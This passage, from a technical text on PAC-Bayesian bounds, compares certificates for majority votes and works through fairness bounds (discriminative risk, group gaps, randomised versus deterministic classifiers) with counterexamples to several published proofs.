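| TicTacToe | 75.9 | 69.8 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
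| Fashion-MNIST | 40.3 | 26.6 | 25.4 | 13.0 |
| MNIST | 26.9 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 4.3 |
| Pendigits | 12.0 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Protein | 73.4 | 54.1 | 52.0 | 34.9 |
| Sensorless | 15.3 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 3.0 |

The partition certificate is never higher than the best older one, and on Adult, Haberman and Svmguide it is about half as high. On seven of the data sets it is within about two percentage points of the measured error, much closer than any older bound came.

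On Svmguide, the factor-two method has a certificate of 17.4% and a test error of 7.0%. The partition method has the same test error and exactly half the certificate. Haberman shows the same pattern. Halving the certificate means using a multiplier of 1 instead of 2, which requires nearly all the weight to be on one voter, so in these cases the certified vote is probably a single decision stump. The weight also seems to have concentrated on one voter on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the seven-method comparison from *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, the factor-two certificates on these two data sets were 47.16% and 53.20%, almost exactly twice the partition certificates. The 22.6% error on MNIST is also what one would expect from a single tree rather than a forest.

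### The loss of accuracy

On MNIST, the user gets a certificate of 23.6% for a classifier with a test error of 22.6%. Minimising the factor-two bound with Gaussian weights gives a certificate of 26.9% and a test error of 8.0%. Few people would accept nearly three times as many errors to lower the certificate by 3.3 points.

The choice of posterior accounts for much of this. The 2025 results below give the partition certificate and then the test error for each posterior, in per cent.

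| Data set | Categorical | Dirichlet | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod-RNA | 24.7 / 23.6 | 29.4 / 28.4 | 39.7 / 12.0 |
| Mushrooms | 7.9 / 4.8 | 7.9 / 4.1 | 15.7 / 0.6 |
| Phishing | 25.8 / 11.1 | 26.8 / 6.5 | 27.2 / 6.5 |
| Svmguide | 8.7 / 7.0 | 9.6 / 5.3 | 13.0 / 6.9 |
| MNIST | 23.6 / 22.6 | 43.7 / 8.0 | not available |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26.6 / 25.4 | 45.9 / 17.0 | not available |

On Phishing, the Dirichlet posterior raises the certificate by one point but lowers test error by more than four, so choosing the lowest certificate would rule it out. If each of the three certificates gets a third of δ, all three hold together, and the user can choose the Dirichlet vote, with its certificate of 26.8%. Splitting δ this way adds only ln 3, or about 1.1, to the numerator of each bound. The choice is harder on Cod-RNA, where halving the test error raises the certificate by 15 points.

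In the 2026 revision's forest results, the Dirichlet posterior gives the lowest partition certificate on Pendigits, Protein and Sensorless, where the categorical posterior gave the lowest in 2025. On Sensorless, Leblanc and Germain now report a certificate of 1.4%, down from 11.4%, against 15.3% for the best older method. That elevenfold gap probably comes more from how they trained the older methods than from the bounds. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* compared seven methods, also with 200 trees on Sensorless, and reported certificates of 2.19% for the factor-two method, 1.95% for the joint error and 1.05% for the binomial method.

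## Measuring fairness by changing the protected attribute

The bounds in the previous sections limit how often a classifier is wrong, but the Seeger-Maurer theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1. *Increasing Fairness via Combination with Learning Guarantees*, a 2024 workshop paper by Bian and Zhang, uses a loss that counts unequal treatment instead of errors. The loss is 1 if changing only the protected attributes in a person's record, such as sex or race, changes the classifier's answer, and 0 otherwise. The discriminative risk of a classifier is the average of this loss over new people, and the empirical discriminative risk is the average over a sample. If changing the recorded sex reverses the decision for 30 of 1,000 loan applicants, the empirical discriminative risk is 0.03.

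The loss compares two predictions from the same classifier, so it needs no true label, and a bank can measure it without waiting to see who repays. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 and a million unlabelled applications gives an upper limit on the expected loss that is 0.0012 above the measured value.

The measure also handles several protected attributes at once, attributes with more than two values, and any number of labels. A program changes the protected values at random with a set probability, so the measured risk depends slightly on that probability and on the random draw. The usage example in the online documentation, *Discriminative risk (DR)*, sets the probability to 0.97.

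### Individual and group fairness

Bian and Zhang say the measure reflects both individual and group fairness. Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly, which normally means choosing a way to measure similarity. The altered copy avoids this choice because it differs from the original only in the protected attributes. They relate the measure to group fairness because the risk is an average over a whole population, including all its subgroups.

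The claim about group fairness is the weaker one, because group criteria compare the rates of two groups, while discriminative risk is an average over everyone. Suppose a lender approves men with odd application numbers and women with even ones. Changing the applicant's sex reverses every decision, so the discriminative risk is 1, yet both groups have an approval rate of one half. A classifier that doesn't use the protected attribute has a discriminative risk of 0, however far apart the groups' approval rates are. Bian and Zhang also offer a version that takes the difference between the two groups' discriminative risks, but it is 0 in both examples.

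### Carrying over the bounds for votes

Bian and Zhang asked whether combining voters cancels bias as it cancels errors. For an input x, let φ(x) be the total weight of the voters whose answers change when the protected attribute is changed. The average of φ over new inputs is the average discriminative risk of the voters. Bian and Zhang state in the 2024 paper that if the vote's answer changes, voters holding at least half of the weight must have changed their answers, so φ(x) ≥ 1/2.

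From there, the proofs are the ones for error, with φ in place of the wrong weight W. Markov's inequality gives the first-order bound,

discriminative risk of the vote ≤ 2·E[φ],

which is twice the voters' average. Applying it to φ² gives the second-order bound,

discriminative risk of the vote ≤ 4·E[φ²].

Here E[φ²] is the probability that two voters drawn independently from ρ both change their answers on the same input. It corresponds to the joint error. When E[φ] is below 1/2, the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality gives a third bound, which corresponds to the C-bound.

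### Two voters out of a hundred

The step to φ ≥ 1/2 is wrong. Suppose that 51 of 100 equally weighted voters vote yes on an applicant and 49 vote no. If two of the 51 switch to no after the alteration, the overall vote changes from yes to no, although the voters who switched hold only 2% of the weight.

If the same thing happens on every input, the discriminative risk of the vote is 1. The first-order bound gives 0.04 and the second-order bound 0.0016. The third bound gives 0, because φ never varies.

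The step works for error because every voter is compared with the same fixed label, so W ≥ 1/2 whenever the vote is wrong. Discriminative risk instead compares each voter's answer with its own answer before the alteration. The 49 voters who said no both times add nothing to φ but still count towards the new result, so an alteration only needs to move enough weight to change the majority.

A vote's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its voters, but its discriminative risk can be fifty times their average, as in this example. Combining voters can also reduce discriminative risk. If each voter changes its answer on a different 2% of inputs and every decision has a wide majority, the vote's discriminative risk is 0.

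### Bounds that depend on the margin

The correct condition uses the margin γ(x), which is the weight of the winning label minus the weight of the runner-up on the original input. When a voter of weight w switches from the winner to the runner-up, one side loses w and the other gains w, so the lead shrinks by 2w. No other switch reduces the lead over any rival by more. The vote's answer can therefore change only if

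φ(x) ≥ γ(x)/2.

In the counterexample the margin is 0.02, so a change of 0.01 is enough to produce a tie. The documentation now gives this condition, and the current version of the paper, *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination* (2023), revised for a 2026 conference, builds new bounds on it. Each one replaces φ by the ratio φ/γ:

- The first-order bound is 2·E[φ/γ].
- The second-order bound is 4·E[(φ/γ)²].
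- The Chebyshev-Cantelli bound uses the mean and variance of φ/γ, and requires the mean to be below 1/2.

These three theorems hold for any number of labels, but they need a positive margin. If the vote is tied on some share of inputs and any voter changes its answer there, the ratio is infinite and the bounds are useless. Near-ties are almost as bad. If voters holding a tenth of the weight change their answers on an input with a margin of 0.02, that input adds 10 to the average in the first-order bound, even though it can add at most 1 to the risk.

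Two corollaries limit this damage. Choose a threshold γ₀, and let η be an upper limit on the share of inputs with a margin below γ₀. Then the discriminative risk of the vote is at most

(2/γ₀)·E[φ] + η, and also at most (4/γ₀²)·E[φ²] + η.

For example, 100 equally weighted voters might split 90 to 10 on nine tenths of the inputs and 51 to 49 on the rest. If changing the protected attribute makes two voters in the majority switch sides on every input, the vote's answer changes only on the inputs where they split 51 to 49, so its discriminative risk is 0.10.

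| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| First order, 2024 version | 0.040 |
| Second order, 2024 version | 0.002 |
| First order with margin | 0.245 |
| Second order with margin | 0.402 |
| Chebyshev-Cantelli with margin | 0.375 |
| First corollary, γ₀ = 0.8 and η = 0.1 | 0.150 |
| Second corollary, γ₀ = 0.8 and η = 0.1 | 0.103 |

Both 2024 bounds are below the true value. The paper presents the corollaries as relaxations of the theorems, but here they are much tighter because they count each case with a small margin once instead of dividing by that margin.

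The new bounds reduce to the old ones when the margin is 1 everywhere, that is, when all voters agree on every original input. The vote is then no more accurate than any one of its voters. Voters' errors can cancel only if the voters disagree, but disagreement also narrows the margin. *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination* therefore says it is less obvious that biases cancel than that errors do, and concludes only that combining voters may sometimes help.

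Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) also give a reason for caution. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, they found that combining neural networks can benefit some groups more than others, as measured by group fairness criteria. Differences between groups in how much the networks' predictions vary can explain the effect.

### Which sample-based bounds hold

All of these are oracle bounds. The current version has two theorems for use with a sample, both based on Hoeffding's inequality. The first is the standard bound for one classifier fixed in advance, which holds for a vote whose weights do not depend on the sample.

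The second theorem is meant to cover every weighting of M voters at once. It states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the discriminative risk of the vote exceeds its empirical value by at most √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ). The proof applies the union bound to the M voters, but the theorem is about their weighted votes, and there can be far more than M of those.

A version of the earlier coin-flip example shows that the theorem fails. Suppose 2,000 voters have random answers for every input, drawn separately for each of the protected attribute's two values, and each voter has a partner that always gives the opposite answer. A training sample of 1,000 inputs involves 2,000 answers, one for each input under each value. With 2,000 pairs of voters to weight, the learner can almost certainly find weights that make the vote's answer yes for every training input under both values. The empirical discriminative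 risk is then 0, and with δ = 0.05 the theorem bounds the true risk by 0.075. But on new inputs the vote's answers under the two values are unrelated, so its true discriminative risk is about one half.

The 2024 paper also has a PAC-Bayesian lemma that applies the square-root form of the theorem to the vote's discriminative risk. The lemma fails on the same example, where it gives at most 0.088 with a uniform prior. As with error, the PAC-Bayesian theorem bounds only the voters' average, E[φ].

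That average can still give a valid certificate through the corollaries. With n = 10,000, KL(ρ‖π) = 5, δ = 0.05 and an average empirical discriminative risk of 0.02, inverting the binary kl gives an upper bound of 0.028 on E[φ]. At γ₀ = 0.8, the first corollary gives 0.070 + η. The learner also needs an upper bound on η, with its own share of δ, from examples not used to choose the weights. But anyone with such examples can measure the vote's own discriminative risk on them and apply Hoeffding's inequality, without the voters' average or the margin.

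Another valid approach is to treat whole votes as the hypotheses, as Zantedeschi and colleagues did for error. The Seeger-Maurer theorem then bounds the discriminative risk of a stochastic vote without a margin or a factor of two. The documentation mentions two PAC-Bayesian bounds for stochastic ensembles but does not state them.

### Experiments on five data sets

Both versions of the paper use the same five data sets, with five-fold cross-validation. The smallest is Ricci, with 118 candidates for promotion in a fire department, and the largest is Income, a version of the Adult data with 30,162 people. Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants, and PPR and PPVR cover reoffending and violent reoffending by criminal defendants.

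In the 2024 experiments, Bian and Zhang altered the protected attributes and measured the change in accuracy. Discriminative risk had a correlation of 0.58 with this change, compared with 0.28 for equal opportunity and −0.09 for demographic parity. They took this as a sign that discriminative risk captures hidden discrimination better. But accuracy can change only where predictions change, so the change in accuracy cannot exceed the discriminative risk. Some correlation between the two therefore follows from how they are defined, which is not true of the two group criteria.

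They also plotted the vote's discriminative risk against the three bounds and found correlations of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.84. A high correlation does not make a bound valid, and the first-order bound held only "in most cases". The current version computes both sides of these inequalities on the same test data. A correct oracle bound holds for every distribution, including one that picks a test example at random, so sampling noise cannot explain an exception. The three margin-based theorems held in all cases, and the older forms held in fewer.

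The following results come from *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*. The gap is the difference in the rate of positive predictions between two groups, defined by sex for Income and by race for PPR. LightGBM is a standard boosting method, FairGBM and AdaFair are boosting methods designed for fairness, and bagging trains decision trees on random samples of the data. POAF, the paper's method, prunes the bagged vote by searching for subsets of voters with both low error and low discriminative risk.

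| Data set | Method | Accuracy | Discriminative risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | LightGBM | 86.1% | 0.001 | 0.169 |
| Income | FairGBM | 86.1% | 0.001 | 0.159 |
| Income | AdaFair | 24.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Income | Bagging | 84.2% | 0.067 | 0.190 |
| Income | POAF | 83.8% | 0.064 | 0.176 |
| PPR | LightGBM | 68.0% | 0.074 | 0.203 |
| PPR | FairGBM | 67.5% | 0.132 | 0.109 |
| PPR | AdaFair | 45.5% | 0 | 0 |
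| PPR | Bagging | 65.4% | 0.211 | 0.136 |
| PPR | POAF | 62.7% | 0.200 | 0.119 |

AdaFair has the same accuracy on Income as a classifier that predicts a high income for everyone. Such a classifier always scores zero because changing the protected attribute never changes its prediction, so AdaFair's zeros are not an achievement.

Pruning lowered discriminative risk only a little on these two data sets. The clearest improvement was on PPVR, where the risk fell from 0.070 to 0.041 and accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.6%. The paper counts this as two significant wins out of nine comparisons, one for sex and one for race. But the program altered both attributes together, so the two wins are the same measurement, which cannot show which attribute caused a change.

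### Features that stand in for the protected one

LightGBM hardly ever changes its prediction on Income when only the protected attributes change, yet it predicts a high income far more often for one sex than for the other. The data include a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a classifier can largely infer a person's sex without the sex column. Altering sex alone leaves such proxies unchanged. On Ricci, every method has a discriminative risk of 0 and a gap of about 0.3 between racial groups. A discriminative risk of 0 does not rule out unfair treatment, though a gap alone does not prove it, since the groups may differ in relevant ways.

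Counterfactual fairness, a criterion from work on causality, accounts for proxies by using the whole record a person would have had if they had belonged to another group. This requires a causal model of how the protected attribute affects the other features, and the results are wrong if that model is wrong. Discriminative risk is easy to compute because it needs no such model, but it leaves the proxies unchanged.

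A case study in the current version, which predicts the first-year grades of 21,790 law students, shows the difference. Two models are designed to satisfy counterfactual fairness by removing the influence of race and sex from test scores and earlier grades. A third omits race and sex but uses the scores and grades unadjusted. All three have a discriminative risk at or near 0. The paper takes this as a sign that the measure can reflect counterfactual fairness, but the third model would have a risk of 0 however strongly race affected the test scores.

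*Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination* treats a discriminative risk of 0 as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. Whether it is necessary is open to dispute. If a test understates one group's ability by ten points, a classifier that adds ten points for that group treats equally able people alike, but it has a positive discriminative risk because its answers change when the group label changes. The PPR results show that reducing the gap between groups can conflict with reducing discriminative risk in practice. Compared with LightGBM, FairGBM nearly halves the gap between racial groups but nearly doubles the discriminative risk.

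The altered records can also be unrealistic. Changing the sex in a married man's record in the Income data produces a woman whose relationship is "husband", a combination that hardly occurs in the training data. The classifier's prediction for such a record may be a poor guide to how it treats real women.

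## Bounding the gap between two groups for a randomised classifier

Group fairness criteria compare the rates of two groups. The Seeger-Maurer theorem bounds averages of a loss. Each group's rate is such an average, but the difference between the two rates is not, so we can apply the theorem to each rate separately and then combine the two bounds.

### One gap, several criteria

Let R_a(h) and R_b(h) be the risks of a classifier h on new people from groups a and b. The group gap is

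F(h) = | R_a(h) − R_b(h) |.

With the zero-one loss, the gap is the difference between the two groups' error rates. Bastian and colleagues obtain the standard fairness criteria by changing the loss and the set of people it is averaged over. Their loss is 1 whenever the classifier withholds the favourable label, regardless of the person's true label. For demographic parity, they average this loss over everyone in each group. For equal opportunity, they average it only over people whose true label is the favourable one. For equalized odds, they compute one gap for each true label and average the two, weighting each by how common its label is.

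A single classifier can score very differently on these criteria. Suppose a randomised classifier decides on 10,000 loan applications. In both groups, it refuses 15% of the people who would repay and approves 5% of those who would not. In the smaller group, 70% of applicants would repay, compared with 50% in the larger one.

| | Smaller group | Larger group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 | |
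| Error rate | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Refusal rate, all applicants (demographic parity) | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Refusal rate, those who would repay (equal opportunity) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Refusal rate, those who would not repay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Equalized odds combines the last two rows, so its gap is also 0.

### The triangle-inequality bound

To bound R_a − R_b from above, we need an upper limit on R_a and a lower limit on R_b. With only the upper limits R_a ≤ 0.16 and R_b ≤ 0.12, for example, R_b could be 0 and the gap could be as large as 0.16. We also don't know in advance which group has the higher true error rate, so we need both limits for each group.

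The theorem applies to each group separately, with the number of examples in that group in place of n, because once we know which group each person belongs to, the members of a group are independent draws from that group's population. Both groups share the same prior and posterior, so the KL divergence is the same for both.

Oneto, Donini and Pontil (2019), in *PAC-Bayes and Fairness*, gave the first PAC-Bayesian bound of this kind, for equal opportunity and equalized odds. Bastian and colleagues extended it to any group gap. By the triangle inequality, the true gap of the randomised classifier can exceed the measured gap by at most the sum of the estimation errors in the two groups:

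F(ρ) ≤ F̂(ρ) + | R_a(ρ) − R̂_a(ρ) | + | R_b(ρ) − R̂_b(ρ) |.

McAllester's square-root bound limits each estimation error. Each group gets half of δ, and a union bound makes both limits hold together. With probability at least 1−δ, for all posteriors at once,

F(ρ) ≤ F̂(ρ) + √( [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n_a/δ) ] / 2n_a ) + √( [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n_b/δ) ] / 2n_b ).

In the loan example, the measured gap in error rates is 0.02. With KL(ρ‖π) = 5 and δ = 0.05, the smaller group adds 0.057 and the larger one adds 0.029, and the bound on the gap is 0.107.

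The smaller group's term dominates the bound because it shrinks only when that group grows. Adding 2,000 applicants from the smaller group would lower the bound to 0.091, while adding 8,000 from the larger group would lower it only to 0.098. Even an unlimited number of applicants from the larger group would not lower it below 0.077. If the 10,000 applicants were split into 500 and 9,500, the bound would be 0.159.

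Equal opportunity compares only people who would repay, which reduces the samples further, to 1,400 in the smaller group and 4,000 in the larger one. The bound is therefore 0.109, even though the measured gap is 0.

### Inverting the kl in each group

Bastian and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by inverting the binary kl in each group. This gives an upper limit R↑ and a lower limit R↓ on each group's risk, and the gap is at most

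max( R↑_a − R↓_b , R↑_b − R↓_a ).

Each of the four limits, an upper and a lower one for each group's error rate, gets a quarter of δ, so the logarithm becomes ln(8√n_a/δ) for group a and ln(8√n_b/δ) for group b. In the loan example, the smaller group's error rate is then at most 0.162 and the larger group's is at least 0.083, a difference of 0.079. The larger group's upper limit minus the smaller group's lower limit is 0.034. The bound on the gap is the larger of these two differences, 0.079.

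This split of δ is more cautious than necessary. The upper and lower limits of a kl interval hold simultaneously, so assigning δ/2 to each group covers all four limits. The last column of the table uses δ/2 per group.

| Criterion | Measured gap | Triangle inequality | kl inversion, δ/4 per limit | kl inversion, δ/2 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 0.02 | 0.107 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| Demographic parity | 0.16 | 0.247 | 0.246 | 0.244 |
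| Equal opportunity | 0 | 0.109 | 0.083 | 0.081 |

Inversion barely improves the demographic parity bound here, because the refusal rates of 0.39 and 0.55 are close to one half. With δ split four ways, Bastian and colleagues' bound is not always tighter than the earlier triangle-inequality bound, although they describe it as tighter. If both rates were exactly one half, their bound would be 0.089 and the earlier one 0.087. With δ/2 per group, the bound from inversion is never looser.

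Since the bound holds for all posteriors, a learner can minimise a weighted sum of this bound and the bound on the error rate. The next section describes experiments that do this.

### A prior built from the unknown distribution

Both bounds depend on KL(ρ‖π), so Oneto and colleagues looked for a prior that would already be close to a good posterior. Let C(h) = R(h) + λF(h), where λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy, and let Ĉ(h) be the same cost measured on the sample. They choose

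ρ(h) proportional to e^(−γĈ(h)), and π(h) proportional to e^(−γC(h)).

A larger γ concentrates both distributions on classifiers that are accurate and fair. Nobody can compute this prior, because it uses the true risks, but it is valid because it depends on the population and not on the sample. The idea goes back to Olivier Catoni's work on ordinary risk.

The KL divergence between the two can still be bounded. Writing out the logarithm of ρ(h)/π(h) and applying Jensen's inequality to the ratio of the normalising constants gives

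KL(ρ‖π) ≤ γ · ( E_ρ[C(h) − Ĉ(h)] + E_π[Ĉ(h) − C(h)] ).

The right-hand side contains only differences between true and measured costs, which PAC-Bayesian theorems bound. The bound for ρ contains KL(ρ‖π), and the bound for π has a KL term of zero. This gives K ≤ a√K + b, where K = KL(ρ‖π) is unknown and a and b depend only on γ, λ, δ and the sample sizes. Solving for K gives K ≤ (a + √b)², a bound the learner can compute without knowing the prior.

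The 2019 proof wrongly treats the ρ-average of the individual classifiers' gaps as the gap of the randomised classifier here, and the two can differ greatly. The result still holds, because the proof of the Seeger-Maurer theorem bounds the average of kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) over individual classifiers before it combines them. The same square-root terms therefore bound the average estimation error of the individual gaps.

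How useful the prior is depends on γ. Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) found in the journal version, *Randomized learning and generalization of fair and private classifiers*, that the bound tightens towards the measured gap as data accumulate only if γ grows no faster than the square root of the smaller group's size. In the loan example, take γ = √2,000, or about 45, and λ = 1. At an overall confidence of 95%, the limit on the KL divergence is then 18.7, and a measured gap of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.147. But the posterior only slightly favours better classifiers. A classifier whose cost is 0.01 higher than the best one's keeps 64% of the best one's weight, whereas minimising the error certificate in the first section reduced such a classifier's weight by a factor of about three million.

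The posterior is also difficult to use. A program can compute every weight exactly for a short list of classifiers, but it has to sample from a very large or infinite set, which adds an error that the bound leaves out. Oneto and colleagues also warn of numerical problems when γ is large. Neither of their papers tests the method on data. Bastian and colleagues implemented it in 2026, but only for distributions over a finite set of voters.

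### Two unfair classifiers with no gap between them

A randomised classifier can have a small gap even when the classifiers it draws from are unfair. Bastian and colleagues give an example with two classifiers of equal weight. The first has a risk of 1 in group a and 0 in group b, and the second has the reverse. Each has a gap of 1, the largest possible. The randomised classifier has a risk of 1/2 in both groups, so its gap is 0.

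With the demographic parity loss, the first classifier refuses everyone in group a and approves everyone in group b. If the prior also gives the two classifiers equal weight, the KL term is zero. For groups of 2,000 and 8,000, the triangle-inequality bound then certifies that the mixture's gap is at most 0.069, even though both classifiers in it discriminate completely.

This certificate is correct if the lender draws a new classifier for every applicant, because everyone then has an even chance. If the lender draws one classifier each morning and uses it all day, one group gets every loan that day. The average gap is then zero only if we let gaps that favour different groups on different days cancel.

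Minimising the gap of the mixture does not discourage a learner from using such pairs. The learner could instead minimise the average gap of the individual classifiers, E_ρ[F(h)], which is 1 in this example. The argument that repairs the 2019 proof also shows that this average exceeds its measured value by at most the same two square-root terms. The allowance for sampling error is therefore no larger than for the mixture's gap, though the measured value may be much higher. Oneto and colleagues' posterior already penalises each classifier's gap, so it would favour a fair classifier over either member of the pair.

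### What the guarantee means for one person

The certificate applies to probabilities before a classifier is drawn, but each applicant receives a single decision. Under the mixture above, two applicants with identical records may get opposite decisions. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) points out that the same person may also get different decisions on different attempts, so a refused applicant could reapply until a favourable classifier is drawn.

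*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) discusses methods that equalise error rates by randomising decisions for some members of the better-served group. Chance picks the people who lose out, and they are not necessarily those about whom the classifier was least certain. A lender using such a method ignores information it already has about them. A guarantee on the group gap does not rule this out, because adding errors to the better-served group closes the gap just as well as removing them from the other.

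There are also arguments for randomising. A deterministic rule gives two nearly identical people different decisions if they fall on opposite sides of its threshold. Choosing at random among several thresholds makes the chance of approval change gradually, as *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) points out. Randomising can also meet a fairness criterion with fewer errors. A deterministic rule must give all applicants with the same record the same decision, so it may be able to equalise approval rates only by approving everyone or no one. In one example from *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), those are the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy demographic parity, and both have an error rate of 1/2, while a randomised classifier satisfies it with an error rate of 3/8.

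*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) adds that a lender can publish the whole mixture, so randomising need not conflict with transparency. But publishing the probabilities doesn't settle whether an equal chance is enough for fairness. An equal chance seems easier to defend when the classifiers disagree only about borderline applicants than when each of them rejects a whole group.

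Oneto and colleagues' 2020 paper also covers a lender that draws one classifier from the posterior and keeps it. The proof uses differential privacy, a limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any outcome of training. If γ is small enough, no single record has much influence on which classifier the lender draws, so that classifier's measured gap is close to its true gap. The guarantee covers the classifier in use, so a small average gap across the two opposite classifiers would not conceal the gap of either one.

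### Fairness bounds outside PAC-Bayes

Other bounds on group gaps use different measures of how much a learner has fitted its sample. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) study equalized odds in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. They measure violations by the larger of the gaps between groups for the two true labels. They first use half of the data to find the most accurate classifier whose measured gap is below a threshold. They then use the other half to adjust its answers at random, with a separate probability for each combination of group and original answer.

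The second step sets only four probabilities, so the bound on the gap does not depend on how rich the original set of classifiers was. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples in the rarest combination of group and label. The theorem does not specify its constant, so it gives no numerical certificate. Woodworth and colleagues give explicit constants for a classifier fixed in advance. In the loan example, where the rarest combination is the 600 people in the smaller group who would not repay, these constants allow a difference of 0.196 between the true and measured gaps.

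Their method trains on a measured constraint instead of minimising the bound, but even this is too hard to compute in general. They prove that a closely related problem for linear classifiers takes exponential time in the worst case, under a standard hardness assumption.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) offers a more practical method for enforcing demographic parity, equalized odds and other criteria that can be written as linear constraints on a classifier's average behaviour within fixed groups. Training is a repeated game in which one player increases the penalties on violated constraints and the other finds the classifier with the lowest error plus penalties. The result is a randomised classifier that draws from the classifiers found in all rounds.

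For typical sets of classifiers, the true violation exceeds the permitted one by an amount that shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of each group's size. The guarantee uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels, and is stated without its constants and logarithmic factors. Training minimises the measured error under measured constraints rather than the guarantee. The constraints apply to the mixture, so two opposite classifiers would satisfy them here too. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, so their figures differ from the gap between groups. In the loan example, the overall refusal rate is 0.518, so their largest demographic parity violation is 0.128, while the gap between the two groups is 0.16.

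Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, bound the average difference between the gap on new data and the gap on the training data, for demographic parity and equalized odds. In place of the KL divergence they use mutual information, which measures how much the learned classifier reveals about its training data. For demographic parity, the simplest version of their bound is

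√( (n/2) · E[ ( 1/(n_a+2) + 1/(n_b+2) )² ] · I ),

where I is the mutual information between the learned parameters and the training records without their labels. If I were 5, the bound would be about 0.099 for groups of 2,000 and 8,000, and 0.063 for two groups of 5,000.

This is an average over all the training sets that might have occurred, so it gives no guarantee for the one actually used. Laakom and colleagues also define the gap on new data as the average gap in a fresh sample, which is positive even for a perfectly fair classifier. With approval rates of one half in groups of 2,000 and 8,000, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.01.

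The tighter bounds replace the classifier's parameters with the losses it produces, which makes them usable for neural networks. Estimating them requires training many models (1,050 runs for each point in the experiments), so a learner cannot minimise them while training a single model.

The term for group sizes motivated a change to training, in which each group supplied half of every batch. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, with 2,500 training examples and gender as the protected attribute, this reduced the demographic parity gap on test data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one fairness method and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another. For a third method, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126. Balanced batches also change the objective that each method minimises, so a lower test gap could come from a lower training gap as well as from less overfitting.

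## Bounding the gap between two groups for a deterministic vote

A small gap for the randomised classifier does not guarantee a small gap for the weighted vote, so a lender that uses the vote needs a bound on the vote's own gap. Suppose 51 of 100 equally weighted voters refuse every applicant from group a, and 49 refuse every applicant from group b. The randomised classifier then refuses 51% of group a and 49% of group b, so its demographic parity gap is 0.02. The vote refuses everyone in group a and approves everyone in group b, so its gap is 1.

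### Why factor two does not carry over

A vote's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its voters, but the vote's gap between groups can't be bounded by a multiple of the randomised classifier's gap. Three equally weighted voters give a counterexample. In group a, two of them are both wrong on the same 15% of the inputs, and no voter is wrong on the rest. In group b, each voter is wrong on a different 10% of the inputs. The average error rate of the voters is 0.10 in both groups, so the randomised classifier has a gap of 0. The vote is wrong on 15% of group a and never wrong on group b, so its gap is 0.15.

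Factor two can still limit the vote's risk in each group separately. The upper limit is 2R(ρ). For a lower limit, we can apply the same argument to right answers. The vote is right at most twice as often as its average voter, so

R(vote) ≥ 2R(ρ) − 1.

This lower limit is above zero only if the average voter is wrong more than half the time. For ordinary error rates it is therefore 0, and the bound on the gap is twice the larger of the two groups' average voter risks. In the three-voter example, the bound is 0.20.

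### Upper and lower limits in each group

Bastian and colleagues tightened both limits in their fairness paper of February 2026. They started from the risk-splitting identity, G = R(h)·i + (1 − R(h))·o, where G is the risk of the randomised classifier, i is its risk on the examples the vote gets wrong, and o is its risk on the examples the vote gets right. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, had used this identity for upper limits on error and named fairness as an application that would also need lower limits.

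For a lower limit, we raise i and o to their largest possible values, which can only increase the right-hand side. Solving for R(h), and using a lower limit on G, gives

R(h) ≥ (G↓ − o↑)/(i↑ − o↑),

where the arrows mark lower and upper limits.

The limits on i and o come from the weights alone, through the partition problem. Let t be the smallest possible error rate of the randomised classifier on an example that the vote gets wrong. For a categorical posterior, which draws single voters, t is the larger half-sum in the most even split of the weights. The same split gives the worst case for an example that the vote gets right, so o is at most 1 − t. With the trivial limits o ≥ 0 and i ≤ 1, the vote's risk in a group lies between

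1 − (1 − G↓)/t and G↑/t.

The formulas also hold for a Dirichlet posterior, with t computed from the incomplete beta function. These limits on i and o hold for any population, including each group separately.

The certificate for the gap is the upper limit for one group minus the lower limit for the other, taken in whichever direction gives the larger value. If g is the corresponding certificate for the randomised classifier, this difference is

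(1 + g)/t − 1.

A risk cannot be negative, so we may replace a negative lower limit with 0, which makes the certificate smaller than this formula gives.

The next table applies the limits to the error rates in the loan example from the previous section, for different values of t. The smaller group has 2,000 applicants and an error rate of 0.12, and the larger has 8,000 and an error rate of 0.10. Throughout, KL(ρ‖π) = 5 and δ = 0.05.

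| t | Upper limit, smaller group | Lower limit, larger group | Certificate for the gap | Formula with negative limits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 0.95 | 0.170 | 0.035 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| 0.9 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.199 |
| 0.667 | 0.243 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.618 |
| 0.5 | 0.323 | 0 | 0.323 | 1.158 |

With many small weights, t is almost one half. The lower limit is then 0, and the certificate is twice the upper limit on one group's risk. It does not depend on the other group's errors, so it would be the same if the two groups had identical error rates.

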